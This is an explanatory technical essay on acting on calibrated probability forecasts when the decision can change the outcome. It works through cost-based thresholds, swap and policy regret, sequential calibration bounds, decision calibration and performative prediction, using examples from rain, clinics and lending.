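# Acting on calibrated predictions when the decision changes the outcome

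## Calibration, decision thresholds and outcomes that depend on the decision

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event, such as rain tomorrow, a patient's return to hospital or a borrower's default. Many institutions follow rules for acting on these numbers. Hospitals offer follow-up care to patients with a high risk score, banks refuse loans or raise the interest rate for applicants with a high predicted chance of default, school districts give extra help to pupils with a low predicted chance of graduating, and AI companies block requests that a classifier scores as probably harmful.

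The usual argument for trusting these rules starts from calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If forecasts are calibrated, someone who acts on them as though they were true probabilities could not do better by interpreting them in any other way. This argument holds only if the action doesn't affect the event. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, but hospitals offer follow-up care to change which patients come back. There is a large literature on how much of the argument still holds when the action does affect the event, and discussing it requires a few definitions.

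### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the subject, gives the standard definition. A predictor p assigns a probability p(x) to each case with features x, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The predictor is perfectly calibrated if E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v it outputs. That is, the event happens in a fraction v of the cases with forecast v. An invented record of 200 days of rain forecasts meets this definition exactly.

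| Forecast chance of rain | Days with this forecast | Days on which it rained | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 15% | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 90% |

A rival who forecast a 25% chance of rain every day would also be calibrated, because it rained on 50 of the 200 days. The two forecasts can differ for the same day without contradiction because each number describes a different pool of days. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) uses the same kind of example to distinguish calibration from accuracy. A predictor that ignores all the evidence and always gives the long-run average is calibrated, but it can't tell one case from another. Pooling can also hide errors, since a disease score may be right on average over a population but wrong for a small group of patients with a particular medical history. Gopalan and Hu therefore go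 on to multicalibration, a stronger property that also requires calibration within each of many subgroups.

Accuracy, in its everyday sense, is the share of yes-or-no calls that are correct. Suppose each forecaster predicts rain when the stated chance is above 50% and no rain otherwise. The forecaster in the table is right on 182 of 200 days, or 91%, and the one who always announces 25% is right on 75% of days.

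Ranking ability is different from calibration. It is commonly measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, a paper on breast cancer, describes the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 0.5 means no ability to rank and 1 means perfect ranking. For the rain table, with ties counting as half, the AUC is 0.89. Halving every forecast leaves the order of the days and the AUC unchanged, but it then rains on 90% of the days with a forecast of 45%. A good AUC is therefore no evidence that the scores can be read as probabilities. In medicine, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), researchers report ranking measures more often than calibration,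 even though miscalibrated scores lead to systematic over- or undertreatment.

Real predictors are never perfectly calibrated. The most popular measure of how far off they are is the expected calibration error, the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by how often each forecast occurs. It is zero for the table and 0.125 for the halved forecasts. However, a tiny change in the forecasts can change the error greatly. If half the days in a place are rainy, a forecaster who announces 50% every day has an error of zero. If the same forecaster instead says 50.001% on the days when it will rain and 49.999% on the others, the two kinds of day are grouped separately, with rain frequencies of 100% and 0%. The error jumps to almost 0.5, even though each forecast has moved by only 0.001 percentage points, too little for anyone using it to notice.

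### From a probability to a decision

Suppose there are two options, to act or not to act. Acting when the event does not happen (a false positive) costs c_FP, and failing to act when it does happen (a false negative) costs c_FN. Correct choices cost nothing. If the event has probability p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_FP and the expected cost of not acting is p × c_FN. Acting is cheaper when

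(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN, that is, when p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

This is the cost-based cut-off, and a decision-maker who applies it follows a threshold rule. Gopalan and Hu put the cost of carrying an umbrella on a dry day at 0.1 and the cost of getting caught in the rain without one at 0.9. The cut-off is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, so one should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. When a false alarm costs more than a miss, the cut-off is above one half. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which concerns the allocation of donated kidneys, sets the cost of wrongly keeping a kidney in the normal sequence of offers at 1 and the cost of wrongly taking it out at 0.5, so the cut-off for keeping it in is two thirds.

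The derivation goes back at least to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which treats the more general case where correct choices also have consequences. Each cost in the formula then becomes the difference in value between the right choice and the wrong one. In the paper's credit card example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the transaction, it loses the whole amount to fraud or earns 2% of a legitimate purchase. For a $1,000 transaction, the wrong choice is $40 worse than the right one if the transaction is legitimate and $1,020 worse if it is fraudulent, so the bank should refuse once the probability of fraud passes 40 / 1,060, or about 4%. Most of the transactions it refuses near that threshold will be legitimate, but refusing them is still the right policy on these figures.

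Calibration matters here because the formula takes a probability as its input. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that with calibrated scores, a user whose costs change knows where to move the cut-off without changing the model. If the cut-off is fixed, the score has to be right only at the cut-off, and elsewhere it just has to fall on the correct side of it.

A rule's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best rule in a stated comparison set. In the umbrella example, over the 200 days in the table, someone who follows the forecasts leaves the umbrella at home on the 100 days with a 5% forecast and gets wet on five of them, for a loss of 4.5. They carry it on the other 100 days, 55 of which stay dry, which adds 5.5 for a total loss of 10. Someone who applies the same cut-off to the halved forecasts carries the umbrella on only 40 days and has a loss of 13,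 a regret of 3 against the best rule based on those forecasts. When forecasts are calibrated, regret against the best rule based on them is zero, as *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves for thresholds on a score.

Regret under this definition depends on the set of rules used for comparison. Someone who hears "25%" every day carries the umbrella every day and incurs a loss of 15. Their regret is zero compared with all rules that use only that forecast, but 5 compared with rules that use the forecasts in the table. So a guarantee of no regret can hold for a decision-maker who does badly, if the forecasts contain little information.

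### When the action changes the outcome

The derivation of the cut-off used the same p on both sides of the inequality. That is valid when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change the chance of rain. A medical treatment can change the chance of the outcome, so there are two probabilities, one with the treatment and one without. Errors also become harder to identify, because if a patient gets follow-up care and stays out of hospital, the record doesn't show whether the care prevented an admission or the prediction was a false alarm.

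Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, supply notation that keeps the two apart. The probability of the outcome is a function p*(x, a) of the person x and the action a. The best decision for a person is the action with the lowest expected loss when the outcome follows p*(x, a). Write a = 1 for treating and a = 0 for not treating, and suppose that a bad outcome costs L and the treatment costs k. Then treating is worthwhile when

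p*(x, 0) − p*(x, 1) > k / L.

The left-hand side of the condition is the reduction in risk. An ordinary risk score estimates the level of risk, which does not appear by itself in the condition. p*(x, a) behaves differently in three situations, and most of the disagreement about calibrated scores is about which situation applies.

Where the action cannot affect the event, p*(x, a) is the same for every a and shrinks to an ordinary forecast p(x). Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast the commuter's umbrella with a rain dance in a drought. If π is the payoff, Y the outcome and a the action, then

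dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a).

The first term on the right depends on what Y will be, so estimating it requires a prediction. The second term contains the action's effect on Y, which is a causal quantity. The second term is zero for umbrellas, which don't affect the rain, and the first is zero for rain dances, because a dance has no payoff apart from the rain it might bring.

Their example of hip and knee replacement shows that this classification takes care. The operation benefits patients only if they live long enough to recover, so the surgeon needs a forecast of survival. Among Medicare patients who had the operation in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months afterwards, as did about 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may have caused them. Treating the rest as a pure prediction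 problem assumes that the operation doesn't affect survival after that month, which seems reasonable but is still a claim about cause and effect.

In many other settings, the action changes only this person's outcome. Kim and Perdomo call this outcome performativity. In their example of an early warning system in schools, help from the district changes a pupil's chance of graduating but not the pupil's past test scores or who enrols. Acting on a prediction can make it less or more likely to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a readmission score that triggers preventive care, so that the predicted readmission does not happen, and a mortality score that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, so that the predicted death does. The mortality score will look excellent in any later audit. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling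 prophecies* analyses this danger formally.

Bank lending is partly an example of this. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note that a high predicted risk of default leads to a higher interest rate, which in turn makes default more likely. To fix this, they suggest predicting default separately for each interest rate. These predictions are action-conditional, in effect estimates of p*(x, a) for every a.

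This repair does not help if the bank's customers learn how the score works and change their payment habits to look safer, because the old relation between habits and default then no longer holds. Here the deployed rule changes how people behave and who appears in the data. Similarly, patients may exaggerate their symptoms to qualify for follow-up care, and a triage system may change who comes to the hospital. The problem can also arise when nobody is trying to manipulate the system. If a navigation service sends every driver leaving a concert down the same side road, the road jams, and one driver's journey time depends on what the service told the others. A function of one person and one action cannot describe these effects, and Kim and Perdomo accept that their framework excludes strategic responses. The broader theory, performative prediction, replaces p*(x, a) with a distribution map,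 a function that gives the whole distribution of data resulting from each model one might deploy. It also has to distinguish predictions that are merely stable under their own effects from those that are optimal.

### Two groups and one treatment

Using a perfect risk score can lead to selecting the wrong people, even when nobody games the score and the population doesn't shift. Suppose a clinic has two groups of 100 patients and can treat only one group.

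| Group | Risk of a bad outcome, untreated | Risk of a bad outcome, treated | Bad outcomes that treatment prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 30 |

A risk score built on untreated patients gives 0.8 to everyone in A and 0.4 to everyone in B. It is perfectly calibrated and ranks the groups correctly by risk. With a cut-off of 0.5, the clinic treats A, and 75 + 40 = 115 patients have a bad outcome. Treating B instead would have led to 80 + 10 = 90 bad outcomes. Treating nobody would have led to 120, so the rule based on the score prevents 5 bad outcomes, whereas treating B would have prevented 30.

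The clinic would have had 25 fewer bad outcomes if it had treated B. This difference is its policy regret against that alternative, which accounts for how outcomes would have changed with the decision. If one instead holds the recorded outcomes fixed, the regret is zero, because the total stays at 115 bad outcomes whichever group the clinic treats.

The score accurately forecast untreated risk, but an audit after A is treated finds that patients with a score of 0.8 have a bad outcome 75% of the time, so the score appears to overstate their risk. Kim and Perdomo describe the same effect in schools, where correct warnings appear inaccurate once the help has worked. The score also looks worse when the clinic makes the better decision. Treating A produces an expected calibration error of 0.025. Treating B saves 25 more patients but produces an error of 0.15, because patients with a score of 0.4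 then have a bad outcome only 10% of the time. An auditor who monitored only calibration would therefore prefer to treat A, which is the worse policy.

More data of the same kind would not help the clinic. In an example from *2-Step Agent* (2026), a patient's health outcome is the sum of a known feature, the treatment dose times its unknown effect, and noise. If the records include features and outcomes but not doses, a decision-maker cannot tell a strong treatment that doctors used sparingly from a weak one that they used freely. A decision-maker who is wrong about past doses draws the wrong conclusion from a perfectly calibrated predictor and makes the expected outcome one unit worse. Given the true average dose, the same decision-maker picks the beneficial action.

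Finding out whether an action changes the outcome generally takes some random assignment. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, explain why a simple comparison fails: whoever made the original predictions looked at the patients' features first, so the people with high and low predictions differed to begin with. A coin toss breaks that link. They also estimate how many people each arm of such an experiment needs. With outcome rates r₀ and r₁ in the two arms and a chi-squared test at the 5% level, the number is

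N = 3.841 × [2(r₀ + r₁) − (r₀ + r₁)²] / [2(r₀ − r₁)²].

For group A, with rates of 0.80 and 0.75, the formula gives about 536 people per arm. For group B, with rates of 0.40 and 0.10, it gives 16. Both figures are low, because the formula puts the expected result exactly at the significance threshold, so a trial of that size would miss the effect about half the time. The difference between the groups is still a problem for a clinic that relies on its own records. If the clinic follows the risk score, it treats only group A, where the benefit is harder to detect.

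## Proofs for outcomes that the decision cannot change

When a decision cannot change the outcome, we can also tell from each past case what loss the other choice would have led to. Acting on calibrated forecasts then leaves no regret. The proof has four steps, and only one of them requires that the decision cannot change the outcome.

### Why calibrated forecasts leave no swap regret

In each of T rounds, a decision-maker sees a forecast p_t, takes an action a_t and incurs a loss ℓ(a_t, y_t), where y_t is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If the event has probability p, the expected loss of action a is

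ℓ(a; p) = (1 − p) × ℓ(a, 0) + p × ℓ(a, 1).

The best response to a forecast v, written b(v), is the action with the lowest ℓ(a; v). With two actions, this is the threshold rule with the cost-based cut-off. Swap regret is the most that the decision-maker could have saved by picking a replacement σ(a) for each action a and using it every time, with the outcomes as they were:

swap regret = max over σ of Σ_t [ℓ(a_t, y_t) − ℓ(σ(a_t), y_t)].

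The proof that best responses to calibrated forecasts have zero swap regret goes as follows.

1. Group the rounds by forecast. Let n_v be the number of rounds with forecast v, and q_v the fraction of them in which the event happened.
2. If the decision-maker takes the same action a throughout a group, the total loss there is n_v × ℓ(a; q_v), because a costs ℓ(a, 1) in a fraction q_v of the rounds and ℓ(a, 0) in the others.
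3. Calibration means that q_v = v, so this total equals n_v × ℓ(a; v). The best response b(v) is by definition the action that makes it smallest.
4. A replacement rule turns b(v) into σ(b(v)), which is again one action for the whole group. It cannot lower the loss in any group, so it cannot lower the sum.

We can illustrate the groups with the rain record from the previous section, using a loss of 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for getting wet.

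| Forecast | Days | Total loss if carrying | Total loss if not carrying | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 9.5 | 4.5 | Leave it at home |
| 15% | 60 | 5.1 | 8.1 | Carry it |
| 90% | 40 | 0.4 | 32.4 | Carry it |

The argument holds for any sequence of outcomes, random or not, provided the frequencies match the forecasts. It also shows that the decision-maker could not have gained even by choosing a different replacement action for each forecast value. Gopalan and Hu give the theorem in this stronger form, together with its converse, that the forecasts must be calibrated if best responding is optimal for every possible decision-maker. To see why, suppose it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 15%. Someone with a cut-off of 20% leaves the umbrella at home on those days and would do better to carry it. The link between calibration and swap regret goes back to Foster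 and Vohra (1997).

### Forecasts that are only roughly calibrated

Suppose now that q_v differs from v and that all losses lie between 0 and 1. Moving the probability from v to q_v changes the expected loss of an action by (q_v − v) × [ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0)], which is at most |q_v − v| in size. For any alternative action a′, this gives a chain of three inequalities:

ℓ(b(v); q_v) ≤ ℓ(b(v); v) + |q_v − v| ≤ ℓ(a′; v) + |q_v − v| ≤ ℓ(a′; q_v) + 2|q_v − v|.

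The middle inequality holds because b(v) is the best response to v, and the outer two each pay once for the gap between forecast and frequency. Multiplying by n_v, adding up the groups and dividing by T shows that the average swap regret per round is at most

2 × Σ_v (n_v / T) × |q_v − v|,

which is twice the expected calibration error.

The factor of two is necessary. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, the forecast is always 50% and the event happens with probability 1/2 + ε. A person who must guess whether it will happen, and loses 1 if wrong, has no reason to prefer either answer. If they guess "no", they are wrong with probability 1/2 + ε, whereas guessing "yes" would make them wrong with probability 1/2 − ε. Their regret is therefore 2ε, twice the calibration error of ε.

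For most users, the bound is far above the actual regret. The halved rain forecasts have a calibration error of 0.125, so the bound is 0.25 a day, while the actual regret is 3 over 200 days, or 0.015 a day.

### Calibration against an adversary

All this assumes that someone can supply calibrated forecasts. That is trivial with a fixed data set, because one can always forecast the average. Foster and Vohra (1998) asked whether a forecaster can stay calibrated on a sequence it knows nothing about, even if an adversary picks each outcome to make the forecasts miscalibrated.

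Hu and Wu (2024) explain in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* that the adversary can defeat any deterministic forecasting rule by making the event happen whenever the forecast is 50% or less and preventing it whenever the forecast is higher. The observed frequency at each forecast value is then 0 or 1, at least 0.5 away from the forecast. Foster and Vohra solved this by drawing the forecast at random. The adversary may know the probabilities of the draw but has to choose the outcome before seeing which forecast is drawn. Their forecaster keeps the total calibration error, Σ_v n_v × |q_v − v|, to the order of T^(2/3), so the average error per round shrinks towards zero like T^(−1/3).

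A later proof by Hart starts with a forecaster who knows the adversary's strategy, and so can announce the true probability of the event in each round. The minimax theorem for two-player games then implies that a forecaster who doesn't know the strategy can do as well by randomising.

Zhang (2026) explains the trade-off behind the exponent 2/3 in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*. If the forecaster uses only m evenly spaced values, rounding adds an error of up to about 1/m per round, or T/m in total. But each value then comes up about T/m times, and chance alone moves the total of its outcomes away from the forecast total by about √(T/m), which adds up to √(mT) over the m values. The two errors balance at m = T^(1/3), where both are of order T^(2/3).

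For more than two decades nobody improved on this. Dagan and colleagues then lowered the exponent by an unspecified constant in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024). They proved that a better forecaster exists but gave no practical way to run it. Zhang's algorithm runs in polynomial time, of order T^(7/2) log T, but that is still about 10^22 steps for a million rounds. Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026).

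On independent fair coin tosses, any forecaster has an error of at least order √T. Qiao and Valiant raised this lower bound to T^0.528 in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020), and Dagan and colleagues raised it again to T^0.54389. After a million rounds, leaving out constant factors, the old upper bound is 10,000, the new one is about 9,500, and the latest lower bound is about 1,800. The true rate is still unknown, and the recent progress matters more for theory than for practical forecasting.

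The newer upper and lower bounds are both based on a board game. The first player picks an empty cell in a row, and the second player puts a plus or a minus there. A plus stands for a forecast value at which the event has happened too often, and a minus for one at which it has happened too rarely. When the first player picks a cell, the second may erase the pluses to its right and the minuses to its left. Erasing signs corresponds to a forecaster offsetting past errors. For example, if the event has happened too often on days with a forecast of 70%, and today's chance is 40%, announcing 70% today brings the record at 70% back towards balance. Calibration is slow because a skilled first player can keep many signs on the board.

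### Errors that cost a decision-maker something

Calibration against an adversary is hard partly because of how calibration error is measured. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who says 40% when the frequency is 20% and 60% when it is 80%. The calibration error is 0.2, but someone whose choice depends only on whether the probability is above 50% would make the same choices with the correct numbers. Several newer measures count only errors that could lead a user to a worse decision, and for some of them a forecaster can guarantee that the average error shrinks much faster as forecasts accumulate.

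Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, groups the rounds by action instead of by forecast. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, define it for a given list of decision-makers. For a yes-or-no event, a predictor is ε-decision-calibrated if, for each decision-maker on the list and each action a,

|E[(y − p) × 1{b(p) = a}]| ≤ ε,

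where the indicator 1{b(p) = a} is 1 when the forecast leads to action a and 0 otherwise. The forecasts have to be right on average over the cases in which the user takes each action. Suppose a forecaster takes the days with a 5% chance of rain and announces 2% on a random half of them and 8% on the rest. Neither number is calibrated, but a commuter with a cut-off of 10% leaves the umbrella at home on all these days, and their average forecast is still 5%.

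The four-step proof needs only a small change. Within the cases that share an action, the errors average out to at most ε, and they can affect the gain from a swap through both the old action's loss and the new action's loss. If changing the outcome from 0 to 1 changes any loss by at most L, each action contributes at most 2Lε. With |A| actions, the swap regret is at most 2L|A|ε, the bound that Tang and colleagues prove. They also show how to learn such a predictor from a number of samples that depends on the number of actions, not on the number of kinds of case. The guarantee covers only the users on the list. In the rain example, someone with a cut-off of 6% would carry an umbrella on days with a forecast of 8%, even though the real chance of rain is below 6%.

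*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for the list. It uses proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster minimises by reporting the true probability. Any decision-maker who best-responds creates such a rule, because forecast p gives them loss ℓ(b(p), y). The U-calibration error is the largest regret under any bounded proper scoring rule, compared with forecasting the long-run average in every round. Every user has vanishing regret against their best single action if and only if this error is small compared with T. For yes-or-no events, checking only the V-shaped scoring rules, which correspond to users with one cut-off and two actions, gives the error to within a factor of two, so low regret for these users implies low regret for all users.

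This regret is weaker than swap regret because it compares the decision maker with someone who knows only the average outcome. Hu and Wu consider a forecaster who says 25% on every dry day and 75% on every rainy day, with equally many dry and rainy days. A commuter with a cut-off of 10% carries the umbrella every day. Someone who heard only the average of 50% would do the same, so the commuter has no regret by this standard, and the U-calibration error is zero. But rain never followed a forecast of 25%, and a commuter who noticed could leave the umbrella at home on half the days.

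Hu and Wu's own measure, the Calibration Decision Loss, includes this kind of waste. For each decision problem, they calculate how much lower the average loss would have been if every forecast v had been replaced with the observed frequency q_v before the user responded. The Calibration Decision Loss is the largest such reduction over all problems with losses between 0 and 1. It is zero only for perfectly calibrated forecasts. It is stricter than swap regret for any one user, as the halved rain forecasts show. The commuter who hears them goes without an umbrella on 160 days, with a loss of 12.6. Carrying it on all 160 days would have given a loss of 14.6, so the swap regret is zero. With corrected forecasts, the commuter could have distinguished 60 of those days from the other 100 and reduced the loss by 3.

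The new measure is related to the expected calibration error (ECE) by ECE² ≤ Calibration Decision Loss ≤ 2 × ECE. The upper bound was proved above. The lower bound allows the loss to be much smaller than the error, and Gopalan and Hu give an example where it is. Forecasts are spread evenly between ε and 1, and each one is too high by ε. A user with a cut-off of c makes a mistake only when the forecast falls between c and c + ε, which happens in a fraction of about ε of cases, and the user loses an amount of order ε each time. With ε = 0.05, the calibration error is 0.05 but no user loses more than about 0.0025 a round. Hu and Wu's forecasting algorithm uses this gap.

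The best known rates against an adversary are as follows. All are totals over T rounds, without constant factors.

| Measure | A forecaster can achieve | An adversary can force |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | T^0.66294 | T^0.54389 |
| Smooth calibration error | T^0.5 | T^0.5 |
| U-calibration error | T^0.5 | T^0.5 |
| Calibration Decision Loss | T^0.5 × log T | T^0.5 |

Smooth calibration error lets errors at neighbouring forecasts cancel, so tiny changes to the forecasts no longer matter. It is the largest value of Σ_t f(p_t) × (y_t − p_t) over all functions f with values between −1 and 1 that change no faster than their argument. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) settled its growth rate. Coin tosses do not force an error of order √T here, because the forecaster can offset past errors with slightly biased forecasts. Ji and Gu's adversary makes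 such corrections harder. When the event has happened more often than forecast, the adversary raises the event's probability further, so the forecaster can offset the error only with high forecasts that are systematically too high.

The fast rate is less useful to decision-makers than it looks. According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a smooth calibration error of ε per round guarantees only that swap regret is at most of order √ε. An average error of T^(−1/2) therefore gives a regret bound of T^(−1/4), which is worse than the T^(−1/3) bound that follows from Foster and Vohra's original result.

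None of these measures determines which of two forecasters to use. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) compare a forecaster who always says 50% with one who is certain and correct on 99% of days. On the remaining days, the second says 49% when the chance is 51%, or the reverse. Every decision-maker does at least as well with the second forecaster, although only the first is calibrated.

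### Checking the error from a sample

A buyer of forecasts usually has a sample of past cases and wants to know how much regret to expect from acting on new ones. Bairaktari and colleagues call a measure actionable if it bounds the swap regret of all users with bounded losses, and testable if a finite sample gives a good estimate of it. They prove that no measure can be both actionable and testable for users who best-respond to the exact forecast.

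Their counterexample is a perfectly calibrated predictor whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No two forecasts in a sample are the same, so with hindsight one can reinterpret each forecast as the outcome that followed it, 0 or 1. This reduces squared loss by at least 1/9 per case. An actionable measure must therefore give an error of at least 1/9 on a sample of any size, even though the true error is zero.

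One solution is to limit which reinterpretations are allowed. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that the required sample size depends on the yes-or-no rules produced by applying a cut-off to the reinterpreted forecasts. If a reinterpretation has to be monotone, so that a higher forecast never means a lower chance, each of these rules is itself a cut-off on the original forecast, and a modest sample is enough. If it only has to be smooth, no finite sample is enough, because a function that changes slowly can still cross 1/2 any number of times through tiny wiggles, and each crossing reverses the decision. The monotone version justifies isotonic regression, a common recalibration method that fits a monotone curve to past outcomes, but it doesn't protect against a predictor whose 60% forecasts come true less often than its 50% forecasts.

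Bairaktari and colleagues keep all the reinterpretations and change the user's behaviour instead. The user rounds each forecast to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, chosen at random so that the average is unchanged, and best-responds to the rounded number. Many cases then share a forecast, so past outcomes become informative about it. Their measure, the Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, is based on a version of the Calibration Decision Loss computed on the rounded forecasts, with m chosen so that this loss and the rounding error 1/m are about equal. If the measure is at most α, a user who rounds to the matching grid has swap regret of at most 4α.

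For a calibrated predictor, the measure's expected value on a sample of T cases is of order T^(−1/2) log T, compared with T^(−1/3) for the usual method of sorting forecasts into bins. This is close to the best possible rate, T^(−1/2). Because of the logarithm, however, the new bound is smaller than the old one only beyond about 24 million cases, if all constants are set to 1. Experiments provide better evidence for data sets of ordinary size. In most of the settings that Bairaktari and colleagues tried, their measure varied less from sample to sample than the alternatives.

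### The step that fails when actions matter

Step 2 of the proof gave the total loss of any action a in a group as n_v × ℓ(a; q_v). The frequency q_v comes from outcomes recorded after the action the decision-maker took, so using it for a different action assumes that the outcomes would have been the same. If the action affects the event, each action a has its own frequency q_v(a), and the correct comparison is between ℓ(b(v); q_v(b(v))) and ℓ(a′; q_v(a′)). Calibration guarantees that q_v(b(v)) = v but does not determine q_v(a′), so step 3 can no longer show that b(v) is best.

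In the previous section's example of a clinic with two groups of patients, let the loss per patient be y + 0.1a, where y is 1 for a bad outcome and a is 1 if the patient is treated. For a given probability p of a bad outcome, the expected loss is p without treatment and p + 0.1 with it, so the best response to every forecast is to treat nobody. The clinic's risk scores, which describe untreated patients, are then perfectly calibrated. Swap regret is also zero, because it holds the outcomes fixed, and treatment then only adds to the loss. Yet the total loss is 120, and treating the 100 patients in group B would have reduced it to 100, including 10 for the treatment.

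A clinic that follows a threshold rule avoids this absurdity by assigning a penalty to false negatives. But that penalty assumes that treatment would have helped those patients, and by how much. Action-conditional predictions are meant to supply this information, which the forecasts lack.

### Policy regret

A decision can also affect later rounds. A customer who is refused a loan might not apply again, and borrowers may adjust to last month's interest rates. Foster and Vohra's setting already allows such effects, since the adversary can react to past forecasts. The calibration bounds and the swap regret calculation still hold, but the regret no longer measures what the decision-maker could have achieved, because different decisions could have changed the later outcomes.

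Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, made this objection precise. In their setting, the player picks an action X_t in each round and sees only the resulting loss, which may depend on the whole history: f_t(X_1, …, X_t). Standard regret compares the player's total loss with

Σ_t f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y),

the loss from playing y in each round after a history in which the player did something else. The environment reacts to one sequence of actions while the player is credited with another. Policy regret compares the player with someone who really played y from the start:

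policy regret = E[Σ_t f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − min over y of Σ_t f_t(y, …, y).

Standard regret and policy regret agree when losses depend only on the current action. Otherwise, standard regret can reward bad behaviour. Suppose one action always leads to a loss of 1 in the following round, whatever the player does next. A player who repeats it forever has almost no standard regret, because every alternative looks just as bad in every round. Arora and colleagues remark that such a player is only learning to make its competitors look bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, a later paper, makes the stronger claim that regret against a fixed action has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

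Policy regret is the right quantity, but no player can guarantee that it will be small. Every player, randomised or not, has some action y that it takes in round 1 with a probability p above zero. Suppose the loss is 0 in round 1, and in every later round it is 1 if the first action was y and 0 otherwise. The player's expected loss over T rounds is p × (T − 1), but playing a different action throughout would have led to no loss, so policy regret grows in proportion to T. With two actions, the adversary can always choose y so that p is at least one half. Standard regret is zero throughout, because the action taken in a round doesn't affect the loss in that round.

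The player in this example makes one irreversible mistake before it has any information, so no learning method can prevent it. This is an extreme case, but the difficulty can also arise after the first move. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that copies the calculations of EXP3, a standard learning algorithm, and sets each action's loss equal to EXP3's current probability of choosing it. EXP3 ends up spreading its choices evenly and losing a constant amount per round, whereas playing any single action throughout would have made the average loss approach zero.

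A positive result is possible if the environment has a bounded memory m, meaning that the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. A penalty for switching from one action to another, for example, requires a memory of 1. Arora and colleagues take any algorithm with low standard regret and divide the T rounds into batches of length τ, where τ > m. The algorithm picks one action per batch, plays it in all τ rounds and then receives only the average loss. Its policy regret has three parts.

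- The algorithm faces T/τ batches as if they were single rounds. If its standard regret over J rounds is R(J), this contributes τ × R(T/τ), because every batch counts for τ rounds.
- In the first m rounds of a batch, the environment still remembers the previous batch, so losses may differ from those of someone who had played the current action all along. After that, the two are identical. The difference is at most 1 per round, or m × T/τ in total.
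- Up to τ rounds may be left over at the end.

If R(J) is of order √J, the total is of order √(Tτ) + mT/τ + τ. Longer batches increase the first term and reduce the second. For a fixed m, setting τ = T^(1/3) makes both of order T^(2/3), and the leftover rounds are negligible. Standard regret of order T^(1/2) thus becomes policy regret of order T^(2/3).

For a million rounds, this means batches of 100. With constants of 1 and a memory of one round, the bound is about 20,000, or 2% of the largest possible loss, compared with a standard regret of 1,000. With a memory of ten rounds, it is about 110,000, or 11%. The player can run the algorithm without knowing m, but needs m to calculate the bound.

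In principle, a clinic could use this method to choose a cut-off by treating each candidate as an action and keeping it in place long enough for the effects of the last one to wear off. The clinic would then be guaranteed to do nearly as well as if it had used the best single cut-off throughout, with all the effects of that cut-off included. This guarantee requires that past decisions stop affecting losses after a known time, which is plausible for a waiting list but false for a patient who has died or a pupil who has left school. It does not require calibration, because the algorithm learns from losses and does not use the forecasts.

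## Proofs for forecasts that change what they predict

An election forecast can change who bothers to vote, and a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on it. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that falsify it. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, in another paper, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a correct forecast can exist even when people react to it, but they did not explain how to find one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an efficient method for finding one and shows that a correct forecast can be close to the worst one available.

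### Why a correct forecast usually exists

Let g(p) be the probability of the event once the forecast p is public. The forecast is correct if g(p) = p. If g is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the probability, then at least one forecast is correct. The difference g(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, where it equals g(0), and it can't be positive at p = 1, where it equals g(1) − 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it must be zero for some p from 0 to 1.

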